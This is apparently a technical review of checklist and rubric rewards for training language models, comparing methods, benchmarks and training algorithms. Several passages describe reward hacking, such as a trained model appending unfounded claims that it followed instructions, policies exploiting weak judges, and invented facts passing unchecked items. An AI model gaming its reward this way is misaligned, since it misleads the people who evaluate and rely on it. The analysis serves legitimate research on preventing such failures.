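Liu and Wang found a more recognizable form of reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using Rubric-ARM, an earlier method whose judge compares two responses against a list of criteria. After GRPO, 56 of the model's 541 answers on IFEval ended with an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. Its average IFEval score fell from 77.0 to 73.8. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to general requests, its score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, though most of that gain disappeared after a correction for style.

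*Multi-Reward Hacking* quotes a formal definition in which whether a reward is hackable depends on which policies are possible. Training on fixed preference pairs may therefore reduce the risk of hacking by making the model less likely to reach a policy that exploits a flaw in the checklist or judge.

### Checklists for conversations with tools

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies checklist rewards to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as search engines and databases. An agent may need several tool calls to answer one message, and a conversation may contain many messages. A single score at the end shows little about what went right or wrong, and a program often cannot check the result.

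CM2 starts with 310,000 synthetic conversations, which automatic checks and GPT-5 reduce to 30,000. The policy, a model with 8 billion parameters, first learns by imitating 8,000 of them. It then trains with reinforcement learning on another 8,000 conversations that are more complex.

GPT-5 writes a separate checklist for each turn, meaning one user message and everything the agent does in response. It works from the original conversation, which shows how another assistant handled the request. Labeling a conversation costs about 10 cents. Each item has a yes/no question, conditions for passing, examples of failure, a weight, and a list of items that must come first. In one example, a van would cost the user more per month than the $500 target. The question is whether the agent suggests cheaper options instead of writing a caption. To pass, the agent must offer at least one way to lower the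 cost and must not write the caption or hashtags.

Building more than 5,000 working tools would be expensive, so CM2 simulates them. If the agent makes exactly the same tool call as in the original conversation, it receives the recorded result. Otherwise, a language model generates a plausible one. The same model, as the judge, also checks the checklist items after every step. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, so running it takes fairly little compute.

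The user's messages also come from the original conversation, so the next one may make no sense if the agent has missed something important. GPT-5 therefore marks some items as essential, and the conversation ends early if the agent fails one.

The agent earns a checklist item's weight when the item changes from unsatisfied to satisfied, if the item's prerequisites have already been met. The weights in each turn add up to 1, and the reward for the conversation is the average over its turns. For example, an agent that earns 0.8 in the first turn and 0.5 in the second receives 0.65. If the group's average is 0.50, the conversation's advantage is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. Zhang and colleagues don't divide this difference by the standard deviation, to make training more stable. Every part of the agent's output in that conversation receives the same advantage.

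They also tried calculating a separate advantage for each turn or each step, which should give the policy more precise information. Both versions improved faster at first but later collapsed, while training with one advantage per conversation continued to improve. Zhang and colleagues think that finer rewards expose the policy to more of the noise from the judge and the simulated tools, whereas a reward for the whole conversation averages some of it out. They therefore recommend detailed criteria but one combined reward per conversation. Groups of 48 conversations also worked better than groups of 24.

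The final version did better than further imitation of the same 8,000 conversations on all the benchmarks below, which test tool use.

| Benchmark | First imitation stage | Further imitation | CM2 | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

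CM2 also beat the much larger judge model on everything except τ²-Bench, so a policy can outperform its judge at a task. τ²-Bench conversations can be far longer than those in CM2's training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a different 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 conversations resembling that benchmark, its score rose from 32.0 to 41.4, compared with 32.8 for imitation training.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning with checklists can teach an agent more than imitation does. They do not show whether the checklists were necessary, because Zhang and colleagues did not train the same policy with another kind of reward. They also did not try DPO.

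### Fixed pairs or fresh responses?

Using fixed pairs usually takes less compute than GRPO. RLCF needs about 95 hours on eight GPUs for scoring and training, or 760 GPU-hours. CM2 trained on 64 GPUs for 680 hours, or about 43,500 GPU-hours. Much of this difference comes from CM2's long conversations and large groups, so it can't all be attributed to GRPO. Still, a developer who has already scored a set of pairs can repeat DPO with new settings in about three hours, whereas every GRPO run needs new responses and judgements.

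The drawback of fixed pairs is that, as the policy changes, its responses may no longer resemble those in the pairs, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. This is probably a smaller problem for RLCF than for methods that take pairs from another model, because RLCF's responses come from the policy itself and training is short. However, the policy still receives no feedback on any new faults it develops during training.

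Viswanathan and colleagues tried only DPO and left for future work algorithms that use the checklist score as a reward. The closest comparison comes from Liu and Wang, who trained the same policy with DPO and GRPO using four different reward methods. Two are versions of their own method, ReVeR, which writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone and scores each response separately. Its judge can run a program to check details such as word counts. The other two, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, use judges that compare responses in pairs. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of instruction following and general assistance, on which the policy averaged 53.9 before training.

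| Reward method | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ReVeR, original | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, checklist writer trained further | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 55.5 | 51.8 |

Fresh responses did not improve the average with any of these methods. With Rubric-ARM, GRPO left the policy worse than before training, while DPO improved it. This fits the idea that fixed pairs partly protect against an easily fooled judge, although the pairwise methods also calculate rewards differently in the two settings.

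DPO also used more than twice as many judgements as GRPO, and might have done worse with the same number. For DPO, Liu and Wang sampled eight responses per prompt, scored each twice with ReVeR, and paired the best with the worst. For GRPO, they sampled six and scored each once. They trained each policy only once, so the small differences between DPO and GRPO with ReVeR may be due to chance.

*TherapyGym* (2026) reports a more closely matched comparison, in which GRPO did much better than DPO. Both algorithms trained the same model to conduct simulated therapy sessions, using the same judge and about 18,000 judged conversations each. On a clinical rating scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.228 before training, 0.342 after DPO and 0.593 after GRPO. However, the judge scored every conversation on the same scale, not on a checklist written for that conversation. The same judge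 also supplied the training reward, which may favor the algorithm that had more opportunity to adapt to that judge. Other judges and a clinician confirmed that GRPO improved the model, but they did not rate the DPO version. *TherapyGym* does not claim that GRPO is better in general.

The length of the conversations might explain why GRPO helped more here than in Liu and Wang's experiment. A therapist's early replies affect what the patient says next, so an improved policy soon reaches situations missing from the fixed conversations. But sampling new responses is not always better for complicated tasks. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) reports that DPO trained stably with a reward made of several parts, while methods that sampled new responses were less stable. The best results came from a version of DPO that learns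 from the ranking of a group of fixed responses.

Online DPO combines the two approaches. At each step, the current policy generates several responses, a scorer picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss. Adding it to these experiments would show whether GRPO's advantage in *TherapyGym* came from training on fresh responses or from using scores instead of preference labels.

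## Does checklist feedback train better models than other kinds of feedback?

DPO can learn from preference labels of any origin, which makes it easy to compare checklists with other feedback. For *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on WildChat prompts and changed where the labels came from. RLCF had four rivals of this kind:

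- Skywork, a reward model with 27 billion parameters.
- ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.
- UltraFeedback's averaged ratings on four fixed qualities, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.
- "AI Judge", in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gives each response 25 overall scores from 0 to 100. The prompt is nearly the same as RLCF's, but there is no checklist.

A fifth baseline, distillation, uses no preference pairs. The policy simply imitates responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

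Three of the five benchmarks, IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, test whether a model follows explicit constraints. The other two, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use requests like those ordinary users send. For these two, a judge compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins.

| Feedback used in training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, hard | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
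|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Distillation | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 (see below) | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| AI Judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

(The IFEval column averages four scores. The July 2025 preprint prints 76.0 for Skywork, but its four scores average 76.4.)

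The preprint gives UltraFeedback an average of 72.6 on FollowBench, but the five scores beside it average 70.1. Three of those scores are identical to AI Judge's, and AI Judge's average is correct, so someone probably copied part of AI Judge's row into UltraFeedback's. If so, 72.6 may be right, which would mean UltraFeedback slightly improved the policy on this measure. It still lowered the IFEval average and FollowBench's soft score.

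### Are checklists better than reward models?

RLCF was the only method that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's title, because Skywork beat RLCF by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval and by half a point on Arena-Hard. Correcting for length roughly halved Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval, to 4.4 points. The corrected scores were 41.5 for Skywork, 38.7 for UltraFeedback, 38.1 for ArmoRM and 37.1 for RLCF. RLCF's score was less than a point above the untrained policy's 36.2.

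The average score over the five columns is 65.8 for RLCF and 65.6 for Skywork. Averaging such different tests is crude, but it shows that RLCF's advantage is in which benchmarks improved, not in the total gain. Skywork made the policy much better at winning general comparisons and raised its InFoBench score, but lowered its IFEval and FollowBench scores. RLCF raised the scores on all three constraint benchmarks without lowering the others. The better choice for a developer depends on what the model is for.

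The claim that RLCF improves results on every benchmark is safe for InFoBench and FollowBench but shakier for IFEval. IFEval has "strict" scores and "loose" ones, which allow some minor cleaning of the response before the check. RLCF raised the loose score for whole prompts from 75.0 to 77.3, but the strict one only from 72.5 to 72.6. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute small differences on IFEval to noise.

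### The same judge without a checklist

Reward models differ from RLCF's judge in size and training as well as in how they score. AI Judge is a closer comparison because it uses the same 72-billion-parameter model as RLCF, with almost the same instructions. Training on AI Judge's labels lowered the policy's scores on all five benchmarks, leaving them 3.4 to 8.0 points below RLCF's. Distillation from the same model lowered four of the five scores. So although RLCF depends on a strong teacher, the teacher alone doesn't explain its gains.

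RLCF also uses verifier programs and makes more judgments than AI Judge. The programs account for only part of the gap. Without them, RLCF's hard score on FollowBench was 73.8, still 3.5 points above AI Judge.

The number of judgments probably doesn't explain the gap either. RLCF did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench when the judge scored each item 3 times instead of 25. With five checklist items plus the universal requirement, that makes 18 scores per response, fewer than AI Judge's 25. The checklist itself is therefore the best explanation for RLCF's advantage over AI Judge, which is the paper's strongest evidence for the method.

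### Which constraints improve?

FollowBench sorts its constraints by type, and RLCF's largest gain was on "content" constraints. In one example, the model must discuss how recent US economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates, and must consider inflation over the same period. A response that leaves out inflation fails the constraint.

| Feedback used in training | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
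|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| Distillation | 61.3 | 85.3 | 80.0 | 57.6 |
| Skywork | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| ArmoRM | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| RLCF | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

Viswanathan and colleagues speculate that checklists encourage a policy to attend to the whole instruction, while other feedback lets it attend to only parts. For example, if a prompt asks for an essay on interest rates that mentions inflation, a reward model may still give a high score to an excellent essay that leaves inflation out. That essay would lose points under a checklist with an item on inflation.

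The results by difficulty offer some support. FollowBench has five levels, each adding one constraint to the last. RLCF raised the hard score by 1.2 points at the first level and by 7.4 at the fifth, where a policy that ignores part of the prompt is most likely to fail. But the fifth level also left more room for improvement, since the untrained policy failed nearly half of those prompts.

The results from testing parts of RLCF separately fit the explanation less well. Only the judge and the programs together raised the content score, and the judge's scores alone lowered it to 55.2. If the checklist directs the policy to the whole instruction, the judge's checklist scores should have helped on their own.

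Chance may explain part of these differences. Every content score in the paper is a multiple of 0.8, which is consistent with a set of 125 prompts. If so, the gain from 60.0 to 66.4 would mean eight more successful responses, and the drop to 55.2 would mean six fewer. Neither figure is precise with a sample of that size.

### How can a worse predictor be a better teacher?

RewardBench counts how often a scorer ranks the better of two responses higher, so guessing would give 50%.

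| Scorer | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklist score | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

Checklist scores beat ArmoRM on difficult chat and trail both reward models elsewhere. Yet training on the same kind of scores produced a policy that followed instructions better. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work that found little connection between how accurate a reward model is and how useful it is for training. They don't test why, but the design of the two tasks suggests some reasons.

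RewardBench uses only pairs with a clear winner and ignores how far apart the two scores are, so it misses some errors that matter in training. Many training pairs have no real winner, and the size of the gap determines which pairs the filter keeps. Skywork scored the two equally good sentences containing "dense" 25.1 points apart, and the correct Spanish translation and the string of gibberish 25.5 points apart. A filter that keeps the largest gaps would treat those two pairs as almost equally informative, although only the translation pair has a real difference in quality. The checklist judge scored the two "dense" sentences 0.7 points apart, so RLCF would probably discard that pair.

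It also matters whether a scorer's errors follow a pattern. Suppose one scorer ranks 90% of pairs correctly and picks the longer response whenever it is wrong, while another ranks only 80% correctly but makes errors with no pattern. The first scorer does better on RewardBench. In training, though, its errors all push the policy toward longer responses, while the second scorer's errors largely cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs. This is a reason to expect that the more accurate scorer won't always be more useful for training, but it doesn't show that Skywork or ArmoRM has such a bias.

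On AlpacaEval, which itself tests a judge's preferences, the policies finish in the same order as their scorers do on RewardBench, with Skywork first, ArmoRM second and RLCF third. On Arena-Hard, however, RLCF beats ArmoRM. A scorer's accuracy at predicting preferences may be a fair guide to how much it will improve a model's general appeal, but a poor guide to how much it will improve the model's obedience to constraints.

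Safety is the checklist's clearest weakness, with the wrong response ranked higher in more than a quarter of pairs, probably because a checklist written from a harmful request tests whether the response fulfils it. *qwen2.5 rlcf* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the notes released with the trained model, reports that the model refuses safe requests considerably less often than the original, which is an improvement, but also refuses unsafe ones modestly less often. On other tasks, including mathematics, it is equal or slightly worse. The notes give no figures for these changes, so it is hard to say how much a developer would give up for better instruction following.

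### Starting from an untrained assistant

Viswanathan and colleagues also applied RLCF to Qwen2.5-7B before any instruction training, and compared it with ordinary finetuning on WildChat conversations.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, hard | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 74.8 | 38.8 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| Finetuning | 43.1 | 79.5 | 55.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
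| RLCF | 46.2 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 19.4 | 11.2 |

Finetuning did better than RLCF on FollowBench but much worse on Arena-Hard, where the model's wins fell by more than half. RLCF left the Arena-Hard score roughly unchanged. A base model may rarely produce a response that satisfies several constraints at once, and DPO can only use the two responses that the model wrote. Examples written by a more capable assistant don't have that limitation. RLCF therefore looks more useful as a later stage of training than as a replacement for the first stage.

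For formatting rules, exact checking is much more effective than either. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on prompts with constraints that code can verify, often several per prompt. This training reached 87.8 on IFEval, while the highest of RLCF's four scores from the same base model was 56.4. The comparison favors exact checking because IFEval tests the kind of rule it trains on, but the gap is still very large. RLCF's baselines did not include exact checking.

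Exact checks can't measure the quality of an answer about interest rates, so exact checks and checklists can be used for different kinds of questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used exact rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone.

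### Medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in fields where correctness matters more than format. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 responses to each prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The training data had about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical checklists and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both from reference answers. Each checklist had 7 to 20 items.

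The simplest baseline had the same judge rate each response from 1 to 10 without a checklist. In relative terms, the best checklist method beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information, did worse than prompt-specific lists. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the requirements and common mistakes that a generic list misses. The result helps answer whether prompt-specific criteria work better than fixed ones, which RLCF left open because the only fixed-criteria method it compared against was UltraFeedback.

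However, the checklist feedback had the benefit of the reference answers, which the simple baseline lacked. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, separates the effect of the checklists from the effect of the reference answers.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall rating | 23.9 |
| Overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
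| Checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8 |

In the two fair comparisons, a checklist improved on the plain rating by 8.1 points without reference answers and by 4.2 points with them. Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a checklist. The difference was 0.3 points, which is too small to support the paper's claim that even its weakest checklist variant "significantly surpasses" the rating with a reference answer.

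The judge is a more serious concern. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in training and also graded the trained models on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as their weak judge and found that policies trained on its verdicts learned to earn credit that stronger judges would refuse. Some of the 31% gain may come from such credit. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because the questions have known answers. The evidence for it is also firmer because Gunjal and colleagues averaged ten evaluations of each model.

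Their best method also, unlike RLCF's, had a judge read the checklist and give a single overall rating. This worked better than adding up separate verdicts on the items. The experiments with ProRubric in medicine suggest the same, so the case for giving a judge a checklist is stronger than the case for summing its scores item by item.

*Rubrics as Rewards* also tests whether checklists help judges predict which answer people prefer. Judge models of several sizes compared an answer that medical practitioners had approved with a version that the researchers had altered. Every judge chose the approved answer more often when it had a checklist, and the smallest judges improved most. This is consistent with RLCF's poor showing on RewardBench, because a checklist can make a general model a better judge but still less accurate than a model trained specifically to predict preferences.

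### A larger model and a smaller one

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, tested checklist training on a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They first built a benchmark of 1,645 conversations, for which human experts wrote both the prompts and the checklists. Some prompts contain six or more instructions. Others depend on something the user said many turns earlier, or on a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation. The experts kept only prompts that had caused a model to fail.

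A response passes only if the judge, o3-mini, accepts it on every item. GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested in late 2025, at 77.9%.

Experts could not write a checklist for every training prompt, so He and colleagues trained one model to write checklists from a small set of expert examples. They trained a second model to judge responses, using human annotators' verdicts, because they found an off-the-shelf judge gave poorer results. They also added criteria of their own to discourage reward hacking. They then trained Llama 4 Maverick with reinforcement learning, and its benchmark score rose by 6.7 percentage points.

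This is better evidence than most that checklist training really improves a model, because people wrote the test's checklists, a different model from the training judge applied them, and partial success earned no credit. But the 6.7-point gain is over the original Llama 4 Maverick. It shows that checklist training works on a large model, but doesn't compare it with training that uses a reward model on the same prompts. CM2's results with tool-using agents also lack this comparison.

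Rao and Callison-Burch ran a much smaller experiment with 402 of the single-turn AdvancedIF prompts. They set aside 81 for validation, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the rest, and used Gemini 3 Flash's checklist scores as the reward. Judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps. At the best checkpoint, the average validation score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that satisfied every checklist item from 21 to 30.

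They chose that checkpoint because it scored highest of ten on the same 81 prompts, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new prompts. When the models wrote new responses and GPT-5.4-mini graded them, the gain shrank to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. Scores on IFEval mostly rose, but not significantly. The experiment had a single run and no comparison with other kinds of feedback, so it mainly shows that the method can be tried with few resources. The selected model's responses were a third shorter than the original's, so checklist rewards do not always produce the long answers seen in the medical experiments with an additive reward.

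### Independent checks

Liu and colleagues came closest to replicating RLCF when they retested the released model on InFoBench and measured 81.5, not the 84.1 reported originally. If the untrained policy still scored 78.1 under their conditions, the gain would be 3.4 points instead of 6.0. However, they may have used a different judge or different settings, which would have changed the starting score too. Because the retest covers only the finished model, it doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same result or whether the reward models would again score lower.

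The conference version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that RLCF also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct when they were trained off-policy on the same data, which consists of responses written by another model. This makes it less likely that the gains depend on something specific to the Qwen family, although the results come from the same research group.

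Cook and colleagues' checklist method with DIVA weights outperformed holistic reward models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which supports the broader claim. RLCF lost to Skywork on this kind of benchmark. Because the two methods differ in policy, weighting and training, the result suggests that RLCF's weak performance there comes from its particular design rather than from checklists in general.

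## What does the method assume about the failures a checklist covers?

A policy trained on checklist scores gets no direct reward for avoiding a fault that no item mentions. The method therefore relies on both conditions in Viswanathan and colleagues' definition of a checklist, which says that a response is acceptable if and only if it passes every item. Coverage means that every unacceptable response fails at least one item, and relevance means that every acceptable response passes them all. Full coverage requires an item for each fault that would make a response unacceptable, unless that fault always occurs alongside another fault on the list.

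Elsewhere, Viswanathan and colleagues describe coverage more loosely, as including "most relevant aspects of quality". A list that covers nine out of ten faults meets that description, but a response with the tenth fault can still get full marks.

### What training needs

Training can tolerate some omissions from the checklist. Suppose a policy makes a certain mistake in 5% of its responses and no item mentions it. How training changes the frequency of that mistake depends on how the mistake affects the score on the existing items.

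The objective in the first section makes this precise. Suppose every response without the mistake has the same reward, and every response with it has a reward that is higher by Δ. For the policy that maximizes the objective,

odds after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β)

The odds are the probability of making the mistake divided by the probability of avoiding it. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β set to 0.05, the results are:

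| Effect of the mistake on the score | Δ | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 10 points out of 100 | −0.1 | 5% | 0.7% |
| None | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Raises it by 10 points | +0.1 | 5% | 28% |

Real scores vary for many other reasons, and training normally stops before the maximum, so only the direction of these changes is informative.

A checklist can safely omit a mistake that makes other items harder to satisfy. If recipes without quantities also tend to have muddled steps, an item about clear steps will reduce both faults. The omission is dangerous when the mistake helps a response pass. For example, a policy that must give the calories per serving can invent a number and still pass if the judge doesn't check it. The same reasoning applies to RLCF, although it trains on pairs instead of scores. An omitted fault will tend to spread if it appears more often in chosen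 responses than in rejected ones.

Training also requires the list to cover the responses the policy will write afterwards, not only those it writes now. The definition doesn't mention this requirement. Under the same formula, a mistake that occurs once in a thousand responses but adds 30 points to the score would rise to 29% of responses. Someone who read a few responses before training would probably miss it. In practice, the overviews that led to RLCF's universal requirement were a fault that became noticeable only through training.

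### Which faults reach a candidate-based list?

The model that writes RLCF's checklists is given four sample responses, so it can list a fault only if at least one response contains that fault or the model generates it without an example. If each response independently has a 5% chance of containing a particular fault, the chance that at least one of the four contains it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

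| Share of responses with the fault | Chance that it appears in four samples | Samples needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 230 |
| 5% | 19% | 45 |
| 20% | 59% | 11 |
| 50% | 94% | 4 |

RLCF raises the chance of seeing an ordinary fault by sampling from models of different sizes. Suppose four models leave out the quantities in 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of their recipes. One sample from each gives a 59% chance of seeing the fault at least once, compared with 19% for four samples from the strongest model.

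Small models don't help reveal faults that take some skill to produce. When asked for a legal precedent, a very small model may write something obviously wrong, while a larger one may invent a plausible case with a convincing citation. If only the two larger models make this kind of mistake, in 1% and 5% of their responses, the chance of seeing it is about 6%. Users are also least likely to catch these mistakes.

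Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which writes RLCF's checklists, must then recognize the fault. If it tends to make the same factual error as the smaller models, the error could appear in all four samples without leading to a checklist item, and more samples wouldn't help. A general item about accuracy might not help either, because the same large model is also the judge. A shared error is plausible because all the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of another method that derives criteria from sampled responses. They argue that the criteria inherit the coverage and biases of the models that wrote the responses.

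However, the 19% figure is for one prompt, and RLCF trains on tens of thousands. If a fault matters for 10,000 prompts, it should appear in the samples for about 1,900 of them. A policy that learns from those prompts to include quantities will probably include them in other recipes too. Training on many prompts therefore makes widespread faults much easier to correct than the table suggests. It helps little with a fault that matters for only one prompt, such as overlooking an interaction between two particular drugs.

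### What happens when an objective leaves something out?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their mathematical model, a person values L attributes of the world, but an agent pursues a proxy objective that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The model has these conditions:

- The person's utility increases with every attribute, and the proxy increases with every attribute it includes.
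- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit of what is feasible, more of one means less of another.
- The agent continues until it can't improve the proxy any further.

Under these conditions, each omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the agent can always raise the proxy by taking resources away from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when this makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. That happens if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and no feasible gain in the others can make up for an unlimited loss in one of them. They prove that this second condition is necessary as well as sufficient. (Formally, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.)

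A small example shows how training on a checklist can improve answers at first and later make them worse. Suppose the value of an answer is √a + √b, where a is the effort spent on what the checklist covers and b is the effort spent on checking facts. The total effort can't exceed 10. Before training, the policy spends 3 on each, for a value of 3.46. Training first uses the spare effort, which raises a to 7 and the value to 4.38. After that, a can rise only if b falls. When a reaches 10 and b reaches 0, the value is 3.16, which is lower than before training.

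Only some of the theorem's conditions hold for a lightly trained language model. Checklists almost always omit something of value, but only some attributes compete for resources. For example, thorough answers are hard to keep short, but a policy can usually improve its formatting without making its facts less accurate. The theorem also allows the agent to choose any feasible combination of attributes. A language model's behaviors are connected, so training it to do one thing well may improve others that the checklist omits.

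A checklist score also has a maximum. Once a response satisfies every item, sacrificing anything more can't raise the score, although a long list can take a while to exhaust, as the very long answers in the medical experiments show. Full optimization is the theorem's condition that fits RLCF least, because the policy receives only about 100 updates on fixed pairs. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that RLCF will make a model worse, but it is a reason to expect more trouble from longer training, particularly with methods such as GRPO that keep scoring new responses.

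### How much do generated lists cover?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared generated checklists with human ones on 1,147 prompts. Two annotators each wrote a list for every prompt without seeing any responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. The finished lists have 2 to 10 yes/no items, most often 4 to 6.

The researchers tested five automatic methods: TICK, OpenRubrics, CheckEval, RocketEval and Auto-Rubric. Recall is the percentage of human items that match at least one generated item.

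| Method | Average number of items | Recall (%) | Generated items that match no human item (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |

CheckEval has the highest recall but still misses nearly half the human items. Zhang and colleagues think it does best because it starts from general criteria chosen by people. TICK, the source of RLCF's direct generation, has the lowest recall. The researchers did not test candidate-based generation, so the table doesn't show how many of the human items RLCF's own lists cover.

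In one of their examples, the generated checklist fails on both coverage and relevance. A user asks for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to the format used by MongoDB, and wants it "to handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human list requires the response to admit this, define which queries it supports, and write code for those. The generated list includes "all the cases" as a requirement and adds others the user didn't ask for, such as a particular software library. As a result, the generated list favors a response that claims to handle everything but offers only a partial converter. The human list favors another response, which explains the problem and proposes a limited version.

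In another example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human list rewards asking for the rate. The generated list checks the arithmetic, so it favors a response that assumes 3%. Sampling responses would not necessarily correct either list. If all four samples accepted the user's premise, they would all share the fault, and the writer would still have to question the premise.

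The choice of list greatly affects judgements. Zhang and colleagues had seven models choose the better response in each pair without a list, with a list of their own, and with the human list. GPT-5.1 was right 51.5%, 54.6% and 82.9% of the time, respectively. Every model was between 22 and 28 percentage points more accurate with the human list than with its own. The gap is partly due to the benchmark being difficult, since the researchers deliberately kept pairs that mislead judges, including ones where the worse response is longer or better formatted. The gap also combines the effects of missing items and irrelevant ones.

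The gap between generated and human-written checklists was widest on safety prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, used as the judge, picked the better response only 25% to 29% of the time with generated lists, far worse than guessing, but about 90% of the time with human lists, which specified when to refuse. This supports the likely explanation for RLCF's poor safety score on RewardBench, which is that a list written from a harmful request tends to reward fulfilling it.

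Generating more lists did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled lists to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's barely changed. With only two human items, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%. So models don't miss the right criteria merely because they make too few attempts. However, the experiment didn't vary the number of responses, so it doesn't show whether candidate-based generation would benefit from more of them.

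### Failures that simple items cannot describe

Some faults are hard to express as a list of separate facts, even for a careful writer. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, give the example of a question about which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient. A good answer names several, but no single dish is essential, so a checklist item for each dish would penalize good answers. An answer about the history of an object can include every stage and still be wrong because the stages are in the wrong order.

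The GAMUT benchmark has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs. Models and expert annotators first describe the structure of a good answer, and fixed rules then turn the description into yes/no checks. For a pool of seven acceptable dishes, the rules might produce the check "mention at least 2 of the following", with optional credit for each dish. For a process, they produce a check for every step and another for the order. A flat checklist can therefore cover these faults if its writer recognizes the structure.

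A yes/no item also hides the difference between leaving something out and getting it wrong. If the item is whether a recipe gives the correct cooking time, a recipe with no time and a recipe with a dangerously short one both get a "no". A policy that doesn't know the answer has nothing to lose by guessing, unless another item covers accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore score each group of checks as

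s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks that the response meets, partly meets, misses and contradicts. A response that meets three checks and misses a fourth scores 0.75. If it contradicts the fourth instead, it scores 0.20.

Even this system doesn't cover every falsehood. It neither rewards nor penalizes a dish outside the list of seven, so a model loses no points for inventing one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.7% on GAMUT, the highest of 14 models, but that figure measures how complete the model's answers are, not the checklists.

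### Why a human list is an imperfect standard

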